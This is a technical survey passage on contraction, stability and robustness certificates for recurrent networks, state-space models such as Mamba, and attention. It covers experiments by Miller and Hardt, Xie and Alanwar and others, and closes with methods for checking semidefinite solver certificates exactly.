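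### Miller and Hardt's comparison of stable and unstable networks

Miller and Hardt trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on four tasks, with and without enforcing contraction after each gradient step. For the plain networks, they kept the spectral norm of $W$ below 1. For the LSTMs, they rescaled the rows of the weight matrices to satisfy a sufficient condition similar to the ones above for gated cells. Lower numbers are better in every row except slot filling, where the network labels the words of a travel query.

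| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words of Wikitext-2, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters of Penn Treebank, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability barely affected the plain networks' performance. Stable LSTMs did clearly worse than unconstrained ones on both language tasks, and on the character-level task they no longer outperformed the plain network.

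The LSTM condition was much stricter than contraction requires, so these losses do not show how much accuracy is lost to contraction itself. The condition kept the forget gate below 0.64, so after ten steps a cell retained at most about 1% of its old content. It also limited the sum of absolute values in each row of recurrent weights into the candidate to 0.091, which left little feedback from the output to the new content. A less conservative condition might have reduced accuracy less. Miller and Hardt also tuned the learning rates and layer sizes for the unconstrained models and reused them for the stable ones.

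Other choices favoured the stable networks. All the models had one layer and used plain gradient descent. On Wikitext-2, training sent gradients back through only 35 words, so even the unconstrained networks had little chance to learn longer dependencies. The stable and unconstrained plain networks scored equally, which therefore shows that contraction does not worsen the score when neither network makes much use of distant inputs.

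### Stability on the data is not a certificate

Miller and Hardt argue that the gap between the LSTMs is misleading, because the unconstrained language models were stable on the data they processed. To test this, they took inputs from the training set, which for a language model are learned word vectors, and used gradient ascent to search for two hidden states that maximized the ratio of their later distance to their initial distance. The largest ratio they found was below 1 over about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model.

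That result is evidence about typical behaviour, but it does not prove contraction, because gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on the maximum. The search also used only 20 random starting points, far too few to cover all the 80-character sequences a user might enter. The network $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2h_t + u_t)$ from the first section is not contracting, yet it would pass such a test on data where the input is always zero.

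Even if the measured ratio were exact, we could infer little from it about how soon the networks forget. If a difference shrinks to 0.9 of its size every 80 steps, it takes about 3,500 steps to shrink a hundredfold.

The other evidence is weaker than it looks. The gradients of the unconstrained models vanished on average over the training set, but a latch also has vanishing gradients, even though it can store a bit indefinitely. Cutting off inputs beyond a moderate window hardly changed the models' accuracy, which shows that they made little use of distant inputs on these tasks. A rare input could still have had a lasting effect with little change in average accuracy.

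For a language model, a proof over all possible data is at least conceivable, because every text is a sequence of known word vectors. It would require an upper bound on the ratio for all these vectors and all reachable states. The truncation results would then apply if the word vectors stay fixed during training, since Miller and Hardt note that their theory carries over to stability on the data in that case.

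### Contraction factors close to 1

The most direct way to lengthen a network's memory is to let $\rho$ approach 1. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) calculates how close to 1 $\rho$ must be for a task in which old inputs lose influence slowly. The network must predict a weighted sum of past random inputs, where an input $j$ steps old has weight $cj^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$.

In a network that contracts by $\rho$, with fixed limits on its sensitivity to the input and on the slope of its readout, the corresponding weight is at most a constant times $\rho^{j-1}$. However large the constant, an exponential eventually falls far below a power law, and from that point on the network misses nearly all of the target. With $\delta = -\log\rho$, this happens at a lag of about $\log(1/\delta)/\delta$. Adding up the squares of the missing weights gives an error of at least

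$$C\left[\frac{\delta}{\log(e/\delta)}\right]^{2\alpha - 1} .$$

For $\alpha = 1.5$, reducing the squared error by a factor of 100 therefore requires $\rho$ to be roughly ten times closer to 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a network with $\rho$ close to 1 can still fit the target badly.

State size is a smaller obstacle, because a sum of exponentials approximates a power law well when the decay rates can be chosen freely. Song proves that the number of states in a linear network needs to grow only as the square of the number of correct digits.

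Song also trained contracting networks at a fixed $\rho$, including diagonal state-space models, in which each entry of a linear state decays at its own rate. The targets had no noise, so a perfect model would have had zero error. The widest diagonal model left the following fractions of the target's variance unexplained:

| Decay of the target's weights | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Exponential, at the rate $\rho$ | 0.0007% |
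| Power law | 1.1% |
| Exponential, slower than $\rho$ | 4.5% |

Widening the diagonal model hardly reduced the error on the slower exponential target. The easiest and hardest targets were both exponential, which supports the explanation that the error comes from the part of the target that outlasts the network's memory. As $\rho$ approached 1, the diagonal model improved steadily, but a gated network stopped improving. The experiment used a context of only 64 steps, so it cannot test the theory at very long lags.

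A network can also have contraction factors close to 1 if some units update less often. A unit that contracts by a factor of 0.9 once every ten steps has an average factor of about 0.99 per step. El Hihi and Bengio built networks with up to six time scales in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* and tested them on sequences of 10 to 100 steps. More time scales made it easier to classify a sequence by a pattern at its beginning. Some channels of the selective state-space model Mamba also decay very slowly.

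A network that forgets slowly also retains errors longer. At $\rho = 0.999$, a persistent input error can move the state 100 times as far as at $\rho = 0.9$, and a wrong initial state can take 693 steps to lose half its effect.

### Orthogonal and marginally stable networks

At $\rho = 1$, distances never grow but need not shrink. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ preserves them exactly, so in the linear network $h_{t+1} = Qh_t + u_t$ the influence of past inputs does not fade and gradients do not vanish. Applying tanh to this update brings back some shrinking, because the slope of tanh is below 1 everywhere except at zero.

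The linear network preserves noise and information equally well. The simplest case, $h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t$, adds up its inputs. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at each step accumulates to a standard deviation of 1 after 10,000 steps, which is enough to obscure a stored value of 1 or −1. A latch would keep the value because it corrects small errors at every step.

Small deviations from a factor of 1 also have large effects over many steps. If training changes the factor from 1 to 0.999, a stored value halves every 693 steps, and if it changes the factor to 1.001, the value grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps. Even when the factor is exactly 1, a persistent input error of size $e$ can move the state by $te$ after $t$ steps, so the incremental gain is infinite.

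Miller and Hardt cite an earlier study that found a strict orthogonality constraint reduced performance on several tasks, and proposed keeping the norm of $W$ within a small distance of 1 instead. This looser constraint lets the norm exceed 1, so it no longer guarantees even that distances between states never grow.

### k-contraction and networks with several equilibria

A Hopfield network can serve as an associative memory by storing each pattern as a separate equilibrium. Dalin, Ofir and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifying k-Contraction without Computing k-Compounds* that a system with more than one equilibrium cannot be contracting in any norm. They work with a weaker property, *k-contraction*, which requires $k$-dimensional volumes to shrink exponentially. For $k = 1$ these volumes are lengths, which gives ordinary contraction, and for $k = 2$ they are areas.

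For a differential equation $\dot h = f(h)$, it is enough that the $k$ largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the Jacobian always add up to less than some negative constant. Lengths may then grow in one direction if they shrink faster in another. For example, take

$$\dot h_1 = -h_1 + 2\tanh(h_1), \qquad \dot h_2 = -2h_2 .$$

The Jacobian is diagonal, and its first entry can be as large as 1, so the system is not contracting. Its first state can settle near 1.92 or −1.92, which lets the system store a bit. But the two diagonal entries always add up to at most −1, so areas shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t}$ and the system is 2-contracting.

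Every bounded solution of a 2-contracting system without time-varying input converges to some equilibrium. Intuitively, a limit cycle cannot exist because the flow would carry the cycle onto itself while shrinking the surface it bounds. A 3-contracting system can have limit cycles.

Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025), in *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, give a simple test for networks of the form $\dot h = Ah + B\phi(Ch + b_v) + b_h$. Let $\alpha_k$ be the average of the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $(A + A^\top)/2$, and let $\sigma_i$ denote the $i$-th largest singular value. If $\phi$ has slopes in $[0,1]$, the network is $k$-contracting when $\alpha_k < 0$ and

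$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i(B)^2\,\sigma_i(C)^2 < k\,\alpha_k^2 .$$

In the example, $A$ has diagonal entries −1 and −2, $B$ has diagonal entries 2 and 0, and $C = I$. The test fails for $k = 1$, because 4 is greater than 1, and succeeds for $k = 2$, because $\alpha_2 = -1.5$ and 4 is less than 4.5. The test uses an unweighted norm, so it can be conservative, but it leads to a direct parameterisation that ordinary gradient descent can train.

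Richardson and colleagues trained such networks to reproduce three simulated systems, each with three states. The first models opinions that converge to a single equilibrium, the second is a Hopfield network with two stable equilibria, and the third has the kind of simple attractor that might model working memory. They used $k = 1$, 2 and 3 respectively. The contracting model in the comparison is a single subnetwork of the kind Kozachkov and colleagues combine into assemblies. The table gives the mean squared errors, averaged over three training runs.

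| Model | Opinions | Hopfield | Attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-contracting Lurie network | 0.00008 | 0.015 | 0.0035 |
| Same network, unconstrained | 0.0037 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Neural differential equation, unconstrained | 0.0002 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Contracting network | 0.00086 | 0.29 | 3.12 |

The contracting network was accurate on the opinion system but poor on the other two, as theory predicts, because it must send every trajectory to the same equilibrium. Choosing $k$ to suit each system does not explain the $k$-contracting network's good results, because $k = 3$ gave similar results on all three. In further tests with 30 states, a version with coupled subnetworks again had the lowest errors, but those tests favoured it because the simulated systems used a coupling matrix of the same form as the model's.

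For a network that reads a sequence, $k$-contraction guarantees much less than contraction does. In the networks Richardson and colleagues study, the data enter only through the initial state. They note that $k$-contraction does not guarantee stability when the system varies with time, and they leave time-varying inputs to future work. $k$-contraction also cannot bound the incremental gain, because an arbitrarily small change near the boundary between two equilibria can determine which one the state approaches.

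### Contraction within regions

A network can also store a bit if it contracts separately around each stored value. For the latch $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + u_t)$ with inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, the intervals from 0.87 to 1 and from −1 to −0.87 are both invariant. Within each interval, the distance between two trajectories shrinks by more than half at every step, and a persistent input error of size $e$ moves the state by less than $e/2$ in the long run. Over time, the state retains only the sign of its past values. The regional methods for invariant sets can certify this kind of contraction around the equilibria of a larger network.

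Writing a new bit needs a separate proof, because the state must pass near zero, where a single step can double the difference between two states. For one neuron, the update increases with both the state and the input, so the proof only has to check the worst case. For a switch to the positive value, this is a state of −1 followed by the smallest allowed inputs. Two inputs of 1.8 take this state to −0.20 and then to 0.89, which lies in the upper interval, so any two consecutive inputs of at least 1.8 set the bit. If writing also takes a limited number of steps in a larger network, a solver-based verifier could check it on the unrolled network.

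## Selective state-space models and attention

In a latch or an LSTM, the hidden state passes through a nonlinearity before it feeds back into itself. The recurrence in a state-space layer is instead linear in the state, and the nonlinear parts of the network come before and after it.

### Layers that set their own decay

In the simplest state-space layers, each entry of the state is a separate channel with the update

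$$h_{t+1} = a_t h_t + b_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the decay and $b_t$ the injection. In S4D, an early version, the decay is a trained constant. Albert Gu and Tri Dao made it depend on the input in their architecture Mamba. A small subnetwork reads the recent inputs and outputs a timescale $\Delta_t > 0$, which sets the decay to $e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$ for a trained $\lambda > 0$. A short timescale preserves the channel's content and admits little new input, while a long one overwrites the content. This makes the layer *selective*. The minGRU, a simplified GRU, does the same with a sigmoid gate.

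| Layer | Decay | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| S4D-type, real decay | $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, constant | $B u_t$ |
| Mamba | $e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$ | $\Delta_t B_t u_t$ |
| minGRU | $1 - \sigma(s_t)$ | $\sigma(s_t)\, W u_t$ |

The quantities $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $s_t$ depend on the layer's input but not on its state. Two copies of the layer with the same input therefore have the same decays, and each step multiplies the difference between their states in each channel by $a_t$, a number in $[0,1)$.

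If the matrices mixed channels, switching between them could make the state grow even if each one were stable. For example, the matrices with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0.5) from the section on contracting networks are both stable, but alternating them can quadruple the state every two steps. Switching between diagonal matrices with entries in $[0,1)$ cannot cause such growth, because none of them can increase $|h|^2$.

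For an exponential rate, the decays must also stay below some $\rho < 1$. Mamba computes its timescale as $\log(1 + e^z)$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the decay can be arbitrarily close to 1. Bounded inputs give the timescale a positive lower bound, but it may be too small to be useful. For one trained model, Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, could certify only that timescales stay above about $10^{-21}$. A channel with $\lambda = 1$ held at that value would take about $7 \times 10^{20}$ steps to lose half its content.

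### Why contraction does not bound the gain

A minGRU channel with one input for the gate and another for the content, $h_{t+1} = (1 - \sigma(s_t))\,h_t + \sigma(s_t)\,p_t$, has no finite incremental gain. If $p$ is held at a large value $M$ until the state is close to $M$, then set to zero, a small change $\delta$ in the gate's input can change the next state by about $M\delta/4$, as in an LSTM, and $M$ can be arbitrarily large. The channel still contracts under every fixed input sequence that keeps $s_t$ above some constant.

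The gain is finite only if the stored state is bounded. In a full network, a normalisation layer before the recurrence provides this bound, because its output lies in a fixed bounded set. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) calculates that without normalisation, the output of a Mamba block can grow as the fifth power of its input. The timescale, $B_t$ and $u_t$ each contribute one power to the injection, and the readout weights and output gate add two more.

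Humphries and Midgley bound the gain of one channel for sequences of any length. They use the exact form of the Mamba update, a weighted average of the old state and a target $c_t = B_t u_t/\lambda$:

$$h_{t+1} = a_t h_t + (1 - a_t)\,c_t .$$

If all targets lie between $-M$ and $M$, so does the state. Mark the quantities of a second run with primes and let $e_t = h_t - h'_t$. Then

$$e_{t+1} = a_t e_t + (1-a_t)(c_t - c'_t) + (a_t - a'_t)(h'_t - c'_t).$$

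The last term contains the change in decay multiplied by the stored state's offset from the new target. It is at most $2M\,|a_t - a'_t|$.

An earlier analysis, *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), bounds the change in decay by $\lambda|\Delta_t - \Delta'_t|$. In a slow channel, the resulting errors hardly fade from one step to the next, so the bound grows linearly with sequence length unless the timescale has a useful lower limit.

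Humphries and Midgley instead assume that the two timescales differ by at most a factor $\kappa$. The weight on the target, $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, is a concave function of $\Delta$ that vanishes at zero, so multiplying $\Delta$ by $\kappa$ multiplies this weight by at most $\kappa$. Hence $|a_t - a'_t| \le (\kappa - 1)(1 - a_t)$, and

$$|e_{t+1}| \le a_t|e_t| + (1 - a_t)\,E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(\kappa - 1),$$

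where $\eta$ is the largest change in the target. The right side is again a weighted average, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds $E$. The same factor $1 - a_t$ limits both how fast the channel forgets and how much error it takes in, which is why the proof needs no minimum rate of forgetting.

For $M = 1$, $\kappa = 1.1$ and $\eta = 0$, the bound is 0.2. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap approaches $2M(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1) \approx 0.095$, so the bound is at most about twice as large as necessary. Mamba's released code uses the slightly different injection in the table. Humphries and Midgley prove a similar bound for that injection if the timescale also has an upper limit.

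### From one channel to a full network

Humphries and Midgley trained two small Mamba-type models on one day of stock-market order data and extended the bound to each whole block, including its convolution, gates and projections. The first model restricts timescales to a fixed range. Its certificate guarantees that a change of size $\delta$ in the first block's normalised input changes the output by at most $9.3 \times 10^6\,\delta$ at any sequence length. A bound built on the additive measure of Cao and colleagues exceeds this after about eight steps and is 540 times as large at 5,000 steps. In the second model, which uses Mamba's own timescale function, the additive bound is larger at every length.

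Across both models, the certificates are between 300,000 and 3 million times the sensitivity that gradient attacks found. Most of this gap comes from combining worst cases that may not occur together. When Humphries and Midgley calculated a bound around one known input sequence, it was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found.

Between blocks, the network adds each block's output to its input through a residual path and normalises the sum. Normalisation divides by the spread of the vector's entries, so it can strongly amplify changes to a nearly constant vector. In the first model, the amplification factor is at most 3.9 on the inputs examined but about 653 at a constant input, and a certificate for all inputs must use the larger value. Combining the two blocks' bounds this way would give a bound above $10^{19}$, so the per-block results do not give a useful guarantee for the stack.

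Other published results cover less of the network than their titles may suggest. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run exponential growth rate of small differences, is never positive. For a Mamba channel, this rate is $-\lambda$ times the average timescale. The theorem is stated for small changes to both the state and the input, but the proof differentiates only with respect to the state and keeps the timescales fixed. It therefore shows that differences do not grow exponentially under a fixed input, but does not account for how the input affects the decay.

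In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) treat the signal that selects the matrices as separate from the signal that drives the state. Their continuous-time model is input-to-state stable (ISS) if the input matrix is bounded and one quadratic Lyapunov function decays at a common rate for every possible selection. This holds even when both signals are the same token, as in Mamba. But the theorem does not compare two trajectories with different selections, so it does not prove incremental ISS.

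Zubić and Scaramuzza also derive an LMI for *passivity*, the property that a system cannot release more energy than it has received. Penalising violations of this LMI at sampled tokens reduced them by about 92% on seven forecasting datasets with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not make forecasts more accurate under disturbances. The penalty applies only to the recurrence, and they state that it does not certify the network with its normalisation and residual paths. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) sketches a local Lipschitz bound but leaves a complete stability analysis open.

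Guarantees for whole stacks are easier to obtain without selection. In *L2RU*, Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) parameterise linear recurrences with a prescribed gain and combine the layers' bounds into one for the network. Simply multiplying layer bounds can give a very loose result. A layer of gain 1 with a residual path has a gain bound of 2, so the product for 24 such layers is about 17 million. *LipSSM* (2026) passes a weighted norm from each layer to the next instead of a single number, which preserves some directional information.

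### Boxes that lose nothing over time

Interval bound propagation encloses every quantity in an interval and sends the intervals through the network. The intervals for several channels together form a box. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* when this method, which takes little compute, remains informative for sequences of any length.

Suppose that a channel's decay lies within $a^r$ of $a^c$, its injection within $b^r$ of $b^c$, and its state within $r$ of $c$. The next state differs from $a^c c + b^c$ by

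$$a(h - c) + (a - a^c)\,c + (b - b^c).$$

With $a^{\mathrm{hi}} = a^c + a^r < 1$, the new centre and radius are therefore

$$c' = a^c c + b^c, \qquad r' = a^{\mathrm{hi}} r + a^r |c| + b^r .$$

If the same ranges apply at every step, these converge to

$$c^* = \frac{b^c}{1 - a^c}, \qquad r^* = \frac{a^r |c^*| + b^r}{1 - a^{\mathrm{hi}}},$$

and the resulting interval is invariant. For decays between 0.88 and 0.92 and injections between 0.9 and 1.1, the centre is 10 and the radius 3.75, so the interval runs from 6.25 to 13.75. The upper end is exact, because constant values of 0.92 and 1.1 lead to it. The lowest possible state in the long run is 7.5, and computing with the endpoints of the intervals instead of centres and radii finds this value too.

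Given the ranges of $a_t$ and $b_t$, the endpoint calculation is exact at every step. The extreme next state always comes from an extreme current state, which the channel can reach, and the choice of decay and injection at one step does not restrict the next. Channels do not mix, so the same holds for each side of the box. All the error comes from computing the ranges of $a_t$ and $b_t$, which depend on the same input and may not reach their extremes together.

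In a stack of layers, the long-run intervals of one layer become the input intervals of the next. Xie and Alanwar use this to certify a text classifier that reads a document after a repeated passage whose words may be perturbed differently in each copy. One certificate covers the limit of infinitely many copies. A second, much looser one covers every number of copies, including none, by enclosing all the states between the zero state and the limit. Computing either certificate takes a fixed number of passes over the passage.

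### Rotating states and gated cells

Boxes can fail completely when a recurrence rotates its state. Xie and Alanwar give the example of a linear network whose matrix, with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.85 of its length. A rotated box does not fit into an axis-aligned box of the same size, so interval arithmetic encloses it in a larger one. This *wrapping effect* multiplies the radius by 1.2 per step. With injections of at most $0.5\varepsilon$ in each entry, the true state never exceeds $4.7\varepsilon$ in length, but after 100 steps the box has a radius of about $2 \times 10^8\,\varepsilon$.

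An ellipsoid avoids this difficulty, since $P = I$ proves that the network contracts. Some state-space layers, including the original form of S4D, use complex decays that rotate the state in this way. For constant complex decays, disks in the complex plane work well because a rotated disk is still a disk. For any sequence length, each disk's radius is at most $\pi/2$ times that of the smallest disk around the calculated centre that contains all reachable states.

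The failure of interval arithmetic on LSTMs is less obvious. Xie and Alanwar construct a contracting LSTM with two hidden units and constant gates. For inputs between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, its reachable states lie in a region whose size is proportional to $\varepsilon$. But for every positive $\varepsilon$, the box that interval arithmetic computes grows until its width is at least 0.94, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ only delays the growth. As in the two-neuron tanh network, this happens because interval arithmetic ignores the signs of the recurrent weights.

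### Results on trained models

Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer models with 64 features per layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without certified training, the word-level models classified 86% to 91% of test reviews correctly. They then measured how much the interval bound overestimated the models' sensitivity to tiny changes in every word vector.

For Mamba, S4D-type and minGRU-type models, this ratio ranged from about 500 to 180,000, which means the boxes were loose, but it changed little as the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 words. With changes of $10^{-8}$, the certificate for infinitely many copies covered 84% to 93.5% of reviews, while the one for every number of copies covered at most 0.5%. Without special training, none of the models could be certified on any review against real synonym substitutions.

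On models with complex decays, real boxes overflowed the computer's number range at 1,024 words of preceding text, while disks remained finite and certified about 90% of reviews in the infinite limit. In the LSTMs and GRUs, the median true dynamics contracted, but the interval calculation expanded differences by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word. Changing a single word 128 steps before the end made every box certificate fail. Zonotopes, which track how errors in different entries relate, reached farther when they had more memory.

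### The slow channels that training misses

Certified training usually adds a penalty for wide output intervals on training documents. In Mamba and minGRU, the optimiser can reduce this penalty in an unintended way, by making channels very slow, with a decay factor $a$ close to 1. A channel's injections shrink along with $1 - a$, so a very slow channel accumulates little uncertainty over a short document. An interval that starts from zero reaches only a fraction $1 - a^n$ of its final radius after $n$ steps. For $a = 0.9999$ and 512 words, this is 5%, even though the final radius may be large.

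Training can thus lower the penalty by slowing channels down, without improving the certificate for long contexts. The S4D-type layer in the study is not affected, because its injection does not shrink as its decay approaches 1. In a first experiment, Mamba and minGRU models lost their infinite-context certificates after standard certified training. Xie and Alanwar attributed most of the failures due to interval width to channels with timescales longer than the 512-word training documents.

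A second experiment included the bound for every number of copies in the loss from the start and limited each channel's time constant to 512 words. The minGRU models reached 83.7% accuracy and certified 72.2% of reviews for every number of copies, 2.8 points less than for the review alone. The Mamba models kept 99% of their certificates, but two of the three training runs ended with accuracy below 78%.

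A gentler training schedule without either change preserved 78.5% of Mamba's certificates in the infinite limit, so the schedule explains part of the first failure. The time limit also weakened memory. After 4,096 further words, the minGRU and Mamba models with the limit retained no detectable evidence of the review. On a separate task that required memory, only a limit of twice the required span preserved the certificates with little loss of recall.

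The guarantees also cover only a narrow range of contexts. The method certified 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for minGRU at every context length when the context was a single neutral word repeated, but it certified none when the context could mix eight different words.

### Why ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A transformer replaces the recurrence with attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of value vectors from the sequence. The weights are a softmax of scores, usually dot products between the current token's query and every token's key. Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that no finite constant bounds how much dot-product attention can amplify input changes.

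With one-dimensional tokens and scores $\alpha x_i x_j$, the output for token $i$ is $\sum_j p_j x_j$, where the $p_j$ are the weights. At $x_i = 0$ all scores are zero and all $n$ weights are equal. Differentiating the output with respect to $x_i$ then gives

$$\frac1n + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(x),$$

where the variance is taken over all the tokens. For tokens 0, 100 and −100 with $\alpha = 1$, the derivative is about 6,667, and spreading the tokens further apart increases it without limit. As in a selective state-space layer, the input both supplies the content and decides how to weight it.

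Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects bounds for inputs in a ball, which grow with the input norm and the sequence length. The dependence on length comes partly from the choice of norm. *EntroPrefill* (2026) measures the largest change in any single token after normalisation. If every score changes by at most $s$, the attention weights change by at most $2s$ in total. With value vectors of norm at most $V$, this contributes at most $2sV$ to the output change, regardless of the number of tokens. The residual paths add 1 to each layer's attention and feedforward factors, and the factors multiply across layers.

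Tighter local bounds use the attention weights at a particular input, as in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025). In the example above, if nearly all the weight fell on one token, the weighted variance would usually be small, and so would the sensitivity. These local bounds do not cover inputs that produce a different attention pattern.

Changing the scores can also help. Kim and colleagues propose scoring tokens by their distance instead of their dot product and prove that the resulting attention is Lipschitz. In the example, tokens at $\pm s$ would receive weights proportional to $e^{-s^2}$, which fall much faster than the variance $s^2$ grows.

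### A growing cache, and depth as time

A transformer stores the keys and values of all previous tokens in a cache. This cache serves as memory, but it grows with every token, so a fixed matrix $P$ or a fixed invariant ellipsoid cannot describe it. Old entries also do not decay, so if two caches differ in their first entry, that difference stays the same as more tokens are added.

Other tokens may dilute the entry's influence, but they do not always do so. A token that scores 10 higher than each of 10,000 others still receives about 69% of the attention. A finite Lipschitz constant for each layer therefore bounds the first token's effect but does not imply that the effect fades.

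Some attention variants have a fixed-size state. Sliding-window attention caches only a fixed number of recent tokens and drops the oldest entry at each step. Gated linear attention and Mamba-2 store a matrix, and at each token they shrink it with gates and add a new key–value product. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) shows that if the gates never exceed $\rho < 1$ and each addition has norm at most $M_B$, the norm of the stored state stays at or below $M_B/(1-\rho)$, and uses such bounds to set a Lipschitz constant for the layer.

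That paper concerns recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block repeatedly to a whole sequence before producing an output, so the recurrence index counts depth. If the block contracts, the repetitions converge to a single fixed point, as in an implicit network. Contraction over depth still allows permanent memory along the sequence. For example, let the state at position $i$ follow $x_i \leftarrow 0.5\,x_i + u_1$, where $u_1$ is the first token. Each repetition halves the distance between two starting guesses, yet every position converges to $2u_1$, so even the millionth position retains the first token.

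A transformer in a control loop can have a contraction guarantee over time if its window has a fixed length. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the whole window as the state and bounds the factor by which each update can scale the difference between two windows. If this factor is below 1, bounded input differences lead to bounded state differences over an unlimited run. The proof assumes a lower limit on the variance that the normalisation layers divide by, because nearly constant vectors could otherwise make the factor too large.

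## When a computed certificate is a proof

Most of the certificates above come from an SDP solver, which works in floating point and returns an approximate solution. They become proofs only after someone has checked that the numbers satisfy the LMI exactly. Even then, the theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers. A chip rounds every result, so the network running on it also needs a bound on the rounding error, which contraction can supply.

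### Why "feasible" does not mean proved

The simplex method can solve a linear program exactly, because some corner of the feasible set is optimal and there are finitely many corners. *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* (Roux, 2025) points out that semidefinite programs have no equivalent method. Semidefinite solvers improve an approximate solution step by step and stop when the remaining constraint violation is small. *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) puts the typical violation at about $10^{-8}$.

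A violation this small can occur even when the network is not contracting. Solvers replace the strict condition $P \succ 0$ by $P \succeq 0$, and multiplying $P$ and $Q$ by a tiny number shrinks any violation of the contraction LMI by the same factor. For example, a single neuron with weight 2 doubles differences at every step when $\phi(x) = x$. Yet with $P = Q = 10^{-9}$ and $\rho = 1$, the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix is $10^{-9}$, well within the tolerance.

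Requiring $P \succeq I$ rules out this case, but not a weight of $1 + 10^{-8}$. With $P = Q = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, the violation is only $10^{-8}$, but if $\phi(x) = x$, the differences between trajectories double about every 69 million steps. A certificate for all future times has to exclude this growth.

Solvers do not reliably warn of such trouble. In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil gave the solver SDPT3 a problem with $3 \times 3$ matrices that has no feasible solution. SDPT3 terminated normally and returned optimal values of 28 for the problem and 143 for its dual. They also tested 85 problems from SDPLIB, a standard benchmark collection. Thirty-two of these are ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make them infeasible, and SDPT3 gave a warning for only five of them. Thirteen of the ill-posed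 problems come from H-infinity control, which deals with energy gains.

Roux shows that a degree-6 polynomial that others had published as an invariant of a two-variable program is not invariant. Lasserre and Magron (2018), in *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization*, explain certain wrong answers by showing that the solver has in effect solved a slightly different problem. For example, the Motzkin polynomial is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares, and adding a constant does not make it one. The best lower bound that sums of squares can prove is therefore $-\infty$. Magron (2019), in *Two-player games between polynomial optimizers and semidefinite solvers*, reports that a solver returned about $-10^{-8}$, which is close to the true minimum of 0 but has no sum-of-squares proof.

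### How to check a certificate

In the LMIs for contraction and gain, the solver can choose $P$ and $Q$ freely, except that $P$ must be symmetric and $Q$ diagonal. Rounding their entries therefore breaks no equation, and only definiteness remains to be tested:

1. Solve with a margin. Require $P \succeq I$, and require the LMI matrix to be at most $-\epsilon I$, with $\epsilon$ well above the solver's tolerance. If $\rho$ or $\gamma$ has already been minimised, loosen it slightly first, because at the optimum there is usually no margin left.
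2. Round $P$, $Q$ and $\rho^2$ to fractions or short decimals. Average $P$ with its transpose and delete any off-diagonal entries of $Q$. For $W$, take the stored weights, since every finite floating-point number is a fraction.
3. Compute the LMI matrix from these fractions in exact arithmetic. Call its negative $M$.
4. Factor $M = LDL^\top$, where $L$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and $D$ is diagonal. If every entry of $D$ is positive, $M$ is positive definite, because $z^\top M z = \sum_i d_i\,(L^\top z)_i^2$.

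For the contraction LMI, the diagonal blocks of $M$ are $\rho^2 P$ and $2Q - P$, so passing the test also proves that $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite. The margin determines how coarse the rounding may be, because changing each entry of an $s \times s$ matrix by at most $\delta$ moves its eigenvalues by at most $s\delta$.

Exact factorisation becomes slow for large matrices because the fractions acquire very long denominators. A theorem by Siegfried Rump makes ordinary floating-point arithmetic sufficient. Let $u$ be the relative rounding error, $2^{-53}$ in double precision, and subtract

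$$c = \frac{(s+1)\,u}{1 - 2(s+1)\,u}\,\mathrm{tr}(M)$$

plus a negligible term for underflow from each diagonal entry of $M$. Then run a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as $R^\top R$ and fails if it meets the square root of a negative number. If it succeeds in floating point on the reduced matrix, $M$ has no negative eigenvalue.

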